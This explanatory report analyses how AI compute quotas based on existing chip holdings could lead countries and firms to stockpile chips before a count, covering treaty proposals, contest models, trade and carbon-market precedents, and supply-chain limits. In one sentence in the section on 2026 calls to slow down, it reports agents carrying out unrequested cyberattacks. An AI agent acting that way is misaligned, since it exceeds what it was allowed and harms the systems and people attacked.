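# Chip Stockpiling Before AI Quotas Based on Existing Holdings

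## What is a holdings-based AI quota, and has anyone proposed one?

A holdings-based AI quota limits how much computing power a country or company may have for AI, in proportion to the AI chips it already holds. Negotiators could use such quotas to divide a worldwide limit among the parties to an agreement. No government has agreed to one. Regulators in other fields have used the same approach, giving out pollution permits according to past pollution and fishing rights according to past catch. Economists know that if a limit depends on what people hold on the day of the count, anyone who expects the count has a reason to hold more by then, or to report more.

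### Chips and compute

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations over a large body of data. Using the finished model to produce answers, called inference, takes more calculations of the same kind. AI chips are faster at this than ordinary processors because they do thousands of calculations at once. A company that wants a leading model connects tens of thousands of these chips into a cluster in a data centre. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute".

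The common unit is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Newer chips are faster, so analysts count a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 as two H100-equivalents. More compute generally means better models, so companies buy as many chips as they can get. In May the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure.

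People who want to slow AI tend to focus on limiting compute because outsiders can count it. A cluster is a building full of expensive machinery with a very large power line, whereas an algorithm can be used by anyone who learns it. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on the facts that AI chips are costly and specialised, that frontier work takes thousands of them, and that the supply chain is narrow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), only a few factories in the world can make the chips, including TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China.

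A limit on hardware weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years the same chips could train a model that would once have needed nine times as many. Some of the stricter proposals therefore restrict research as well.

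### Thresholds, caps and quotas

Most law so far has set thresholds for a single training run. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both counted floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one elementary calculation. A stricter rule might forbid any run above 10^24 operations. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would reach that limit in about 29 days. Their owner could buy a hundred thousand more without breaking the rule, as long as no single run exceeded the limit.

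A cap limits a total, such as the number of chips all the parties hold, the operations they run in a year, or the electricity those operations use. A quota is one party's share of the cap. Unlike a threshold, which is the same for everyone, a cap has to be divided among the parties. One way is to base each party's share on its existing holdings. This is probably the first method that comes to mind when the parties with the most chips are also the ones whose signatures the agreement most needs.

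Regulators call this way of dividing a cap grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the standard formula from carbon markets:

A = γH

Here A is the number of permits a company receives, H is its past or baseline-period emissions, and γ is a fraction between zero and one, which the regulator lowers over time. With γ at 0.9, a steelworks that emitted 100,000 tonnes gets permits for 90,000. In a chip quota, H would be the number of H100-equivalents a party holds on the baseline date.

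Bornstein and Bedi do not make that substitution. They describe grandfathering but don't adopt it, citing work that finds it weak at encouraging investment in efficient technology and unpopular with policymakers. For AI they prefer benchmarks. A company would get free permits for electricity based on the number of operations it runs, multiplied by a standard figure for the watts each operation should take, with an adjustment for special cases. An efficient company could sell its leftover permits. The scheme covers only inference, because they think a cap on training would do too much harm to research. Permits are divided among companies, not countries, and depend on what a company does with its chips now, so it would get none for chips it had in a warehouse on some past date.

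The letter γ hides a choice that matters a great deal for stockpiling. Suppose one country holds 600,000 H100-equivalents and another holds 400,000. They might agree on a fixed-total cap of 500,000 and divide it by holdings, in which case the first country's quota is

500,000 × (600,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 300,000.

Or they might agree on a proportional freeze, under which each keeps a set fraction of what it has. At one half, the first country's quota is

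0.5 × 600,000 = 300,000.

The figures match only because neither country has bought extra chips yet. Under the fixed-total cap, γ is the cap divided by total holdings, so no party knows it until after the count, and a country that buys more chips beforehand gains quota at the other's expense. Under the proportional freeze, the treaty states γ in advance. A country that buys more chips raises both its own quota and the overall cap, while the other country's quota stays the same.

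### What people have proposed

None of the prominent proposals from the past year or so centres on allocating quotas purely by existing holdings. Most don't address how shares would be divided, but a few would favour existing holders in other ways.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, could well cause human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 is among the strictest proposed. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would stop new training at a scale that companies had already reached. Any cluster larger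 than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a monitored facility.

The agreement they outline has no national shares, and a country with a million chips faces the same limit as a country with a thousand. Still, owners keep their chips and can keep running existing models on them. Scher and colleagues also admit that a state that left the agreement with its chips intact might build something dangerous before others could stop it. So a large holding would be worth having even under a treaty that did not formally reward it.

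In February 2026, Christoph proposed tradable permits for AI training in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, on the World Economic Forum's website. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits measured in units of compute, and would need more per unit if independent evaluators judged their safeguards poor. Christoph thinks compute would be straightforward to measure because cloud companies already bill by the hour of chip use. He refers to permit auctions, whose revenue could pay for audits and infrastructure in poorer countries, and proposes no special treatment for those who hold chips. Under an auction, a stockpile would not entitle its owner to permits, although the owner would presumably bid more for them. Christoph also mentions that Europe's carbon market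 gave out too many permits at the start.

The most elaborate plan is "Plan A", from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The group thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author did some of the writing for the plan. Both countries then share one limit on AI capabilities, which they raise at the same time and rate.

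That ceiling equalises what the two sides may build, which is close to the opposite of a holdings rule. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Where Plan A does cap quantities of compute, the caps depend on how the compute is used. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) reports worldwide limits of 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer inference that keeps no record of users' data, 100 million for a partly private kind, and 100 billion for inference with no such privacy. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) explains that Plan A would also use cap-and-trade for consumer chips if their production headed towards about twice its present level.

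According to the same critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. That gap matters for holdings too. In the scenario, nations ban practices that a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. A country's chip stock is surely part of its clout. If negotiators settle quota shares by bargaining, a country with more chips may get a larger share even if the agreement has no formula tying shares to holdings.

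A cruder proposal comes closer to rewarding holdings outright. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Continuations, suggests that the US and China limit the gigawatts of additional data centres that each may build. Such a deal would leave existing data centres untouched, which in the formula means setting γ to one for existing capacity. A government that expected the deal would want as many data centres as possible to count as existing when it took effect.

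Two proposals for regulating companies use proportions and are easy to mistake for a proportional freeze. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that American companies devote a minimum share of their compute to serving outside customers, for example 70%, and another share, perhaps 25%, to safety research that they publish. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed instead a maximum share for research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research would have to cut that to around 20%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI systems begin improving one another at runaway speed by about a year.

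The arithmetic looks like γH. At 15%, a company with 100,000 chips may use 15,000 of them to make models more capable, and one with 200,000 may use 30,000. But the percentage applies to the compute that auditors verify in regular disclosures, so a company would gain from buying chips in any year and would have no special reason to acquire them before a particular date.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

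Talk of limits moved from think tanks to AI companies in the second half of 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

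*'All Together Now' in AI*, by the commentator Parekh (2026), reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. President Trump's administration turned the idea down, and Parekh writes that Beijing did too. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that staying ahead of China was important, though he wanted AI companies held accountable for what they made.

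Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), and the White House afterwards announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

This debate had little to do with quantities of chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to work on the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait would be the same however many chips a company held, so buying more would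 not change it.

Amodei does, however, have a view on who should hold the chips. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced hardware, and he argues that pacing need not end the United States' lead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think both American camps aim to contain China. Even readers who discount the source can expect Chinese negotiators to see a pacing deal the same way.

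### Permanent second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 6 October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides.

Their claim covers pacing deals in general, but it applies especially to a holdings rule, because the formula itself would keep the second-place party in second place. If two parties' holdings are multiplied by the same γ, the ratio between them stays what it was on the baseline date, even if γ later falls. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. A holdings-based quota would fix that ratio by treaty. Even if China spent the next twenty years building better chip factories, its share would not change unless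 the parties agreed to count holdings again.

A government in that position can refuse to sign, or hold out for another rule, such as Plan A's common ceiling. It can also improve its ratio by buying more chips before the count, which is the only option that doesn't need anyone else's consent. If the United States backs the talks with a serious threat, refusing becomes less attractive and buying early becomes more attractive. The leader also has a reason to buy, because every chip its rival adds before the baseline date reduces the advantage that the treaty would preserve.

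China may not reason this way. The critique of Plan A puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity supply and much else, so its leaders may not believe that they are losing or that they need a deal. A Plan A author replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want an agreement, and that if China caught up, the Americans would become the more eager side. Astral Codex Ten argues that the enforced tie under Plan A would suit China, but a holdings rule would not give China a tie.

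Goldstein and Salib's argument also implies that a holdings rule is less likely. If everyone is sure that China would reject one, negotiators will not write it, and chips bought to raise the count will earn no quota. The incentive to catch up is strongest while such a rule looks possible and nobody has settled the date of the count. A buyer who guesses wrong still has working chips, so it loses only the extra money spent on buying them sooner, or in greater numbers, than it otherwise would have.

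## What would an extra chip be worth before the count?

Buying a chip to have it counted is worthwhile when the quota it brings is worth more than the chip's net cost, c, which is the price minus whatever the chip would earn its owner anyway. A company that would have bought the same chip a year later loses only a year's interest and the fall in price over that year, so its c is small. A company with no use for the chip loses nearly the whole price. For many buyers, c is already near zero, because a company normally keeps buying until the next chip only just pays for itself. Such a company will buy at least slightly more for almost any reward, if it can get more chips.

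The value of a unit of quota, written v, is what a party would pay for permission to run one more H100-equivalent under the cap. If parties are allowed to trade quota, v is the market price. Otherwise, each party has its own v, which for a government may include the military value of staying ahead of a rival.

### How much quota a chip brings

Under a fixed-total cap of size C, a party that holds h of the world's K chips receives C × h/K. When it buys one more chip, both h and K rise by one, and its quota grows by

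C(h + 1)/(K + 1) − Ch/K ≈ (C/K)(1 − s),

where s is the party's share of all holdings, h/K. The first factor, C/K, is the average quota per chip. The second is there because every new chip dilutes the quota attached to all the chips in the count, and some of those belong to the buyer. A party that owned every chip in the world would gain nothing from another, since it would have the whole cap already. A very small holder dilutes almost nobody but other people, and gains nearly the full C/K.

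Under a proportional freeze there is no dilution. An extra chip brings γ of quota to whoever buys it. So buying for the count pays when

(C/K)(1 − s) × v > c under a fixed-total cap, and
γ × v > c under a proportional freeze.

### Two holders, with 90 chips and 10

Suppose one party holds 90 chips and the other 10, roughly the American advantage in AI compute that Parrack reports. (The arithmetic is the same if the numbers are in millions.) They agree to halve the total, through either a fixed-total cap of 50 or a freeze with γ at 0.5. If nobody buys anything, both rules give quotas of 45 and 5. Let a unit of quota be worth four times the net cost of a chip, so v = 4c.

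| Rule and holder | Quota from one extra chip | Worth of that quota | Lowest v at which buying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, holder of 90 | 0.05 | 0.2c | 20c |
| Fixed total, holder of 10 | 0.45 | 1.8c | 2.2c |
| Freeze, either holder | 0.5 | 2c | 2c |

Under the fixed total quota, only the small holder rushes to buy. If it adds 10 chips, it has 20 out of 110, and its quota rises from 5 to 9.1. The extra 4.1 units are worth about 16c and cost 10c. Each further chip adds less quota than the one before, because the total number of chips and the buyer's share of them both keep growing. The small holder does best by stopping when it holds about 44 chips, which gives it a quota of 16.5. By then the large holder has lost 11.5 units of quota, worth 46c, even though it still has all its chips.

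The large holder can also buy chips, but at these values it would be wasting money. If the small holder has doubled its holdings to 20, the large holder must double its own from 90 to 180 to get its quota back to 45. The quotas are then 45 and 5 again, so the two parties have bought 100 chips between them without either gaining any quota. The large holder has paid 90c to recover 4.1 units, which makes sense only if a unit is worth at least 22c to it. A government might value a unit that highly if it thinks its security depends on the lead. Otherwise it would do better to put its effort into the negotiations, for instance to get an earlier baseline date.

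Rivalry strengthens the motive to stockpile when the total quota is fixed, because any quota one party gains comes from the other. If the small holder cares as much about reducing its rival's quota as about raising its own, the value of each extra chip to it doubles from 1.8c to 3.6c. With the same preferences, the large holder's value per chip rises only from 0.2c to 0.4c, so the large holder still doesn't buy.

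The freeze produces a different kind of rush because both holders gain 2c on a chip that costs c. The leader has as much reason to buy as the laggard, and the gain is the same on the hundredth extra chip as on the first. If both double their holdings, the quotas become 90 and 10 and the cap doubles from 50 to 100. An agreement meant to halve the world's usable compute then leaves it at its original level, while both parties own twice as many chips. The rush stops only when chips become more expensive or harder to get, or when the cap is so loose that a unit of quota is worth less than 2c.

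### A contest among many holders

A standard economic model for this sort of competition is the one Gordon Tullock published in 1980 to describe lobbying. In the version set out in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024), each of n contestants pays to produce some output and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the total output. If nobody produces anything, they split the prize equally. Each contestant's best choice depends on its rivals' total output, but not on how that total is divided among them. A party preparing for a chip count would therefore need to estimate everyone else's combined holdings, but would not need to know how many chips each rival has.

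Let the prize be the whole quota, worth V = vC, and let each party choose its number of chips, x, at a net cost of c each. If all the parties together hold X, a party keeps buying until one more chip brings in exactly what it costs:

V(X − x)/X² = c.

When the n parties are alike, X = nx, and the equation gives

total spending = cX = V(n − 1)/n.

Together, two parties spend half of the quota's value, ten spend 90%, and a hundred spend 99%. Since the parties are alike, each ends up with the share it would have had if nobody had spent anything. *The Effects of Rent Seeking over Tradable Pollution Permits* (Hanley and MacKenzie, 2010) finds the same fraction for companies that compete for free pollution permits under a fixed cap.

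The result assumes that shares are exactly proportional to effort and that every unit of effort costs the same for every party. It also assumes that the parties choose at the same time, know what the prize is worth, and act only for themselves. Hanley and MacKenzie also treat the quantity of permits as divisible, which suits a quota. The 2024 paper allows the cost of each further unit to rise, as it would if buyers bid up the price of scarce chips, but not to fall. If costs fall, as with large discounts for bulk orders, the contest may have no stable outcome.

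The waste is smaller with chips than with lobbying, for two reasons. First, chips do useful work, whereas lobbying produces nothing except a bigger share, so only the chips' net cost belongs in the formula. Second, the contestants in Tullock's model start from zero, while the parties to a chip agreement already own many chips. Suppose again that the cap is 50 and v = 4c, so that V = 200c, and that two parties hold 50 chips each. One more chip would bring either party 0.25 of quota, worth exactly c. Neither has any reason to buy, because together they already hold the 100 chips that the contest would have led them to acquire.

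If the same 100 chips were divided equally among ten holders, each would go from 10 chips to 18, for a total of 180. Together they would have spent 80c, but each would still have a quota of 5. The amount of buying therefore depends a great deal on the number of separate claimants, and a treaty that assigns quotas to companies leads to more buying than one that assigns them to two governments. The exception is when the two governments' holdings are as unequal as 90 and 10, because the smaller holder then behaves much like one of the ten.

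Real negotiations may fall between a fixed total and a freeze, with governments announcing a provisional cap and then loosening it as the claims come in. Hanley and MacKenzie model this by letting the cap grow by a fraction μ for every unit that the companies spend. Total spending becomes

V(n − 1)/n ÷ (1 − μV),

where V is now the value of the provisional cap at the going permit price. If μV is a half, spending is double what it would be under a fixed cap. As μV approaches one, spending grows without limit, because the loosening alone repays the cost of each unit. This is the same situation as the freeze in the example, where γv was larger than c and neither holder had a reason to stop.

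However, a looser cap also makes each permit cheaper, which weakens the incentive to spend money on winning permits. Hanley and MacKenzie find that a responsive regulator may face more spending or less, depending on whether the larger number of permits outweighs the fall in their price. They note that in many existing markets the price is extremely sensitive to the number of permits. If the same were true of compute, the permits under a generous cap would be worth less in total than those under a tight one. Nobody knows whether it would be, since no market in compute permits exists.

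They also find that companies expecting to buy permits afterwards tend to compete harder than those expecting to sell, because buyers gain from the lower price. A company with a large allocation to sell may even push for a stricter cap.

American law has prevented this kind of loosening before. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which created a market in sulphur dioxide permits, cut every emitter's allocation proportionally if lobbying pushed the total above the target. A similar clause in a chip treaty would turn a freeze into a cap with a fixed total.

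### Quotas that companies saw coming

The idea that people produce more because they expect a limit on production is an old one in trade economics. In a voluntary export restraint, a country agrees to limit its exports, usually because the importing country has threatened something worse. Fewer goods reach the importing country, prices there rise, and a licence to export becomes valuable. Governments have often given out the licences according to each company's previous sales. Anderson (1992) showed in *Domino Dumping, I* that exporters who face the prospect of such a restraint therefore have an incentive to export more beforehand. In the terms used here, the loss on the extra sales is c and the value of a licence is v.

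Anderson also found that the exporters' own government has different interests from the companies, and may want to tax or subsidise the extra exports depending on the circumstances. The same is probably roughly true of chips. A country's government would see its companies' purchases as a waste if they were only competing for parts of a fixed national quota, but it would have a reason to help pay for them if they raised the country's own share.

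In Anderson's sequel, *Domino Dumping II* (1993), any chance of a future restraint is enough to produce the effect. Blonigen and Park (2001), in *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Antidumping Policy*, tested the theory on American investigations of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices, from 1980 to 1995. They report evidence consistent with Anderson's hypothesis, but it doesn't show how strongly chip buyers would respond.

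The same problem can recur in carbon markets when companies' current emissions affect how many free permits they get later. Böhringer and Lange's *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, written as the European Union was planning its market, uses a two-period model to study companies that anticipate this effect. Such a company expects each tonne it emits now to earn it part of a permit later, so it cuts pollution less than it otherwise would. A laggard such as China would want chip holdings to be recounted, but each planned recount would give everyone a new reason to buy chips before it.

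Countries could have a reason to stockpile even without a formula. Harstad and Eskeland (2010), in *Trading for the future*, consider a government that likes to give more permits to companies that seem to need them. Companies know this and buy extra permits to look needy, which pushes the price above the real cost of cutting pollution. According to the working-paper version, *Trading for the Future* (2007), the damage can be bad enough that banning trade would be better when the companies are much alike, permits are very valuable, and the government redistributes them often. It suggests that the remedy is a government that can commit itself not to intervene. Negotiators who set compute shares by judging each country's "needs" would invite the same behaviour, with data centres as the evidence of need.

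Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, describes the result as a race for future rights on top of the race for the resource. This fits chips well because companies were competing for them long before anyone discussed quotas. Nash argues that such a race is harder to run when people don't know what the government will measure. A company may not know whether negotiators will count chips, computing power or gigawatts, or it may suspect that they will count holdings as of a date already past. Either doubt lowers the extra quota it can expect from buying more chips.

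Where companies do know the rule, some act on it quite precisely. From 2013, European factories whose output had fallen below certain thresholds were to lose part of their free carbon permits. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2014), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement. They estimate that plants raised production to meet the thresholds in 2012, making 5.8 million tonnes of excess clinker, about 4% of the EU's output. Conditions were unusually favourable, though, because the rule was certain, the thresholds were public, and a plant running below its usual level could make more clinker without building anything.

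### When the prospect of a cap discourages buying

So far c has stood for the whole net cost of a chip. But part of that cost comes from the cap itself, since a party that may use only half its chips has no use for another one. An expected cap therefore encourages buying, because larger holdings would bring a larger quota, but it also discourages buying, because some of the chips would sit idle.

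Bornstein and Bedi put the price of an H100 at $30,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip bought today would earn $12,000 after running costs in the year before a cap takes effect, and another $18,000 over the next three years, after which it wears out. Without a cap, the buyer breaks even. If a cap leaves everyone with surplus chips, the chip earns nothing after the first year and the buyer loses $18,000, not counting the value of any quota the chip brings.

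Under a freeze with γ at 0.5, the buyer receives half a unit of quota in return. If the quota lasts only three years, a whole unit is worth about $18,000, because it lets its owner run one chip that would otherwise have been idle. The half unit is therefore worth about $9,000. The buyer still loses about $9,000, so the prospect of the cap discourages the purchase.

If the quota lasts another six years, the owner will have to buy new chips to keep using it. But the cap keeps compute scarce, so suppose the right to run a chip is worth $5,000 a year beyond the cost of the chip. A unit of quota is then worth $48,000 and the half unit $24,000, which leaves the buyer $6,000 ahead. Under the fixed total in the earlier example, the holder of 10 chips would receive 0.45 of a unit, worth $21,600, and come out $3,600 ahead. The holder of 90 would receive quota worth $2,400 against a loss of $18,000,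 so the same expected cap gives the leader a strong reason to buy less.

In general, if a chip brings a quota of g and would have earned L after the cap date without a cap, the prospect of a cap encourages buying when gv is larger than L and discourages it when gv is smaller. A small existing share, a long-lasting quota, and a cap that makes compute scarce and expensive all strengthen the incentive to buy. Buying well ahead of the cap also lowers L, because the chip has done more of its work by the time the cap takes effect.

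A freeze at present levels is the special case in which γ is one. Every counted chip then comes with full permission to run it, so no chips sit idle and gv cannot be less than L. The suggestion on the Continuations blog to limit only additional data centres is a freeze of this kind. The risk of idle chips would not deter buyers who expected such a freeze.

Uncertainty enters in a slightly surprising way. If the cap has probability π, and the chip would lose an amount c₀ in a world without one, buying pays when

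π(gv − L) > c₀.

For a chip that would just pay for itself, c₀ is zero, and any positive probability of a cap is enough to justify buying it, which agrees with Anderson's result. For a chip that would lose $3,000 without a cap, the buyer under the freeze needs to think a cap more likely than not, since it stands to gain $6,000 if the cap comes.

The strongest argument against buying early is the chance of a cap that ignores existing holdings. An auction of permits, like those Christoph mentions, would leave the early buyer with an idle chip and no quota. In the example, the buyer gains $6,000 if the freeze arrives and loses $18,000 if the auction does. Even if the chip would pay for itself without either policy, the company should buy it only if it thinks the freeze is more than three times as likely as the auction. A company that expects some limit on compute, but has no view on which kind,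 therefore has reason to hold back.

Buyers may also buy less for fear of triggering the limit. Blonigen and Ohno (1998), in *Endogenous protection, foreign direct investment and protection-building trade*, trace this idea to a 1976 paper by Bhagwati and Srinivasan, which found that a country exports less when it knows that higher exports will provoke tighter quotas. The two theories predict opposite behaviour, and there were examples of both among Japanese carmakers. In September 1980, while American officials were investigating car imports, Toyota and Nissan said they expected their shipments to the United States to slow, but Honda said it wanted to ship more.

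Honda looks like one of Anderson's exporters, building up sales before the licences were handed out. But Honda was also the only Japanese carmaker that had recently opened or committed to a large factory in the United States, and a limit on imports would not apply to cars made there. In Blonigen and Ohno's model, a company in that position increases its exports to provoke restrictions that will fall on its competitors. The evidence from 1980 consists of public statements, which fit either explanation.

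An AI company or a government could be in Honda's position if much of its compute was exempt from the agreement or located where inspectors would not find it. It would gain from a strict cap on everyone else, and a conspicuous burst of buying might help bring one about.

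## Could countries and firms add chips quickly enough to matter?

Anyone who wants more chips before holdings are counted has to get them from suppliers that have already promised much of next year's output to other customers. A rich buyer can outbid those customers within weeks, but new factories take years to build. If the stock keeps growing at its recent rate, the chips delivered in 2027 will have more computing power than all those sold up to now, so a party's share at a count a year away would depend mainly on how many of the new chips it gets.

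### How many chips exist, and who has them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an article by the research group Epoch AI. About 16 million of these were running, assuming that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock had tripled in a year. It also found that the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months.

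These figures allow a rough estimate of total shipments by the end of 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If shipments have kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the industry will have shipped about 33 million more during 2026, for a total of about 53 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents this year. Since Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the world's AI compute, that implies a similar figure for the year, about 35 million from all makers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and the totals include chips that have since worn out.

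Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone has about a quarter of everything sold since 2022, most of it in chips of its own design called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That ratio of about seven to one is somewhat below the nine to one that Parrack uses. Counting by owner instead of location would probably favour the United States more, because American companies often build data centres abroad. China's figure is less certain than America's because smugglers had brought in somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000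 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

### From silicon to electricity

The first step in making an AI chip is to print the logic circuits that do the calculating onto a silicon wafer, nearly always in a TSMC factory. Epoch AI estimates that this happens about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so any chip that ships within four months of an announcement was already in production at the time. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic production for their AI chips. A rich buyer could have obtained more of this capacity by outbidding the makers of phones and other electronics.

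Adding chips quickly is harder now. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that TSMC's advanced production lines were still too full in July to meet demand from Nvidia and its rivals. By August, chip designers were signing long-term deals to secure capacity, according to Liu (2026) in *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals*. Spending more can add factories, but this takes years. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

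The logic needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most HBM, and a chipmaker must have it at least eight weeks before shipping. HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a Micron executive said he had not seen such a gap between supply and demand in 25 years. Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that memory makers had finished much of their negotiating over 2027 capacity by August. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to catch up before late 2028, according to Herbst (2026) in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*.

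The market research firm TrendForce expects the price of HBM to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). That would raise the cost of memory for a 144-gigabyte chip from about $1,900 to about $4,300. A customer who pays around $40,000 for one of Nvidia's best chips can absorb the increase. Getting the memory is harder, because HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, and the production lines that stack it in layers are growing much more slowly than the price.

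TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side in one package, using a process called CoWoS, about eight weeks before shipment. The four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, so an AI company seeking more would have to outbid mostly other AI companies. Over a longer period, investment has greatly expanded capacity, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI.

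Other companies build the finished chips into servers. Installing these in a data centre can take weeks or months after delivery, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, though extra crews can presumably shorten that. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that building a large AI data centre and bringing it into operation takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years. Expanding a site that already has a building and power can be much faster. According to Epoch AI's records, Colossus 1 in Tennessee went from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025.

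Electricity is the last requirement. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice what its chips draw. A million new chips therefore need about two gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. A new two-gigawatt grid connection usually takes years. A company can install gas turbines on its own site, but turbine makers also have long waiting lists.

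If the treaty counted uninstalled chips, a buyer who wanted only to raise its count could store them in a warehouse, without a data center or the electricity to run them. New chips would then take about four months to get, provided a factory had room for the order, and chips from another owner willing to sell would take a few days.

### A few months or a few years

If two governments announced in January that they would count chips at the end of June, every chip that could ship before late April would already be in production. New orders could affect only the last ten weeks of deliveries. Chipmakers could sell any reserve stock and prioritize their most powerful models, but beyond that, buyers would be bidding for a nearly fixed supply. Prices would rise, some chips would go to different customers, and much of the money spent on stockpiling would go to Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers.

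With two or three years' notice, suppliers could make more chips, as the growth in CoWoS capacity shows. But everyone would know roughly when a rush before a cap would end, and a memory company that spends billions on a factory needs customers for many years afterwards. Memory makers already have to consider the risk of overcapacity when the present shortage ends, which Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. If they expected governments to limit the world's chips soon, they would probably build less, even while customers were asking for more.

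Countries and firms trying to raise their count quickly might also avoid the memory shortage altogether. Analysts calculate H100-equivalents from a chip's processing speed and ignore its memory, so a chip with slow, widely available memory can score as high as one with HBM. Huawei already makes such a chip, the Ascend 950PR. It has the same computing silicon as the 950DT, but Epoch AI thinks it uses a cheaper type of memory that Chinese factories produce in quantity. The 950PR is worse at some work, but it would earn as much quota as the 950DT under a treaty that used H100-equivalents. A company that had to design such a chip from scratch probably wouldn't have it ready for a count held within a year, but might for one three years away.

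### What the quota would add to existing demand

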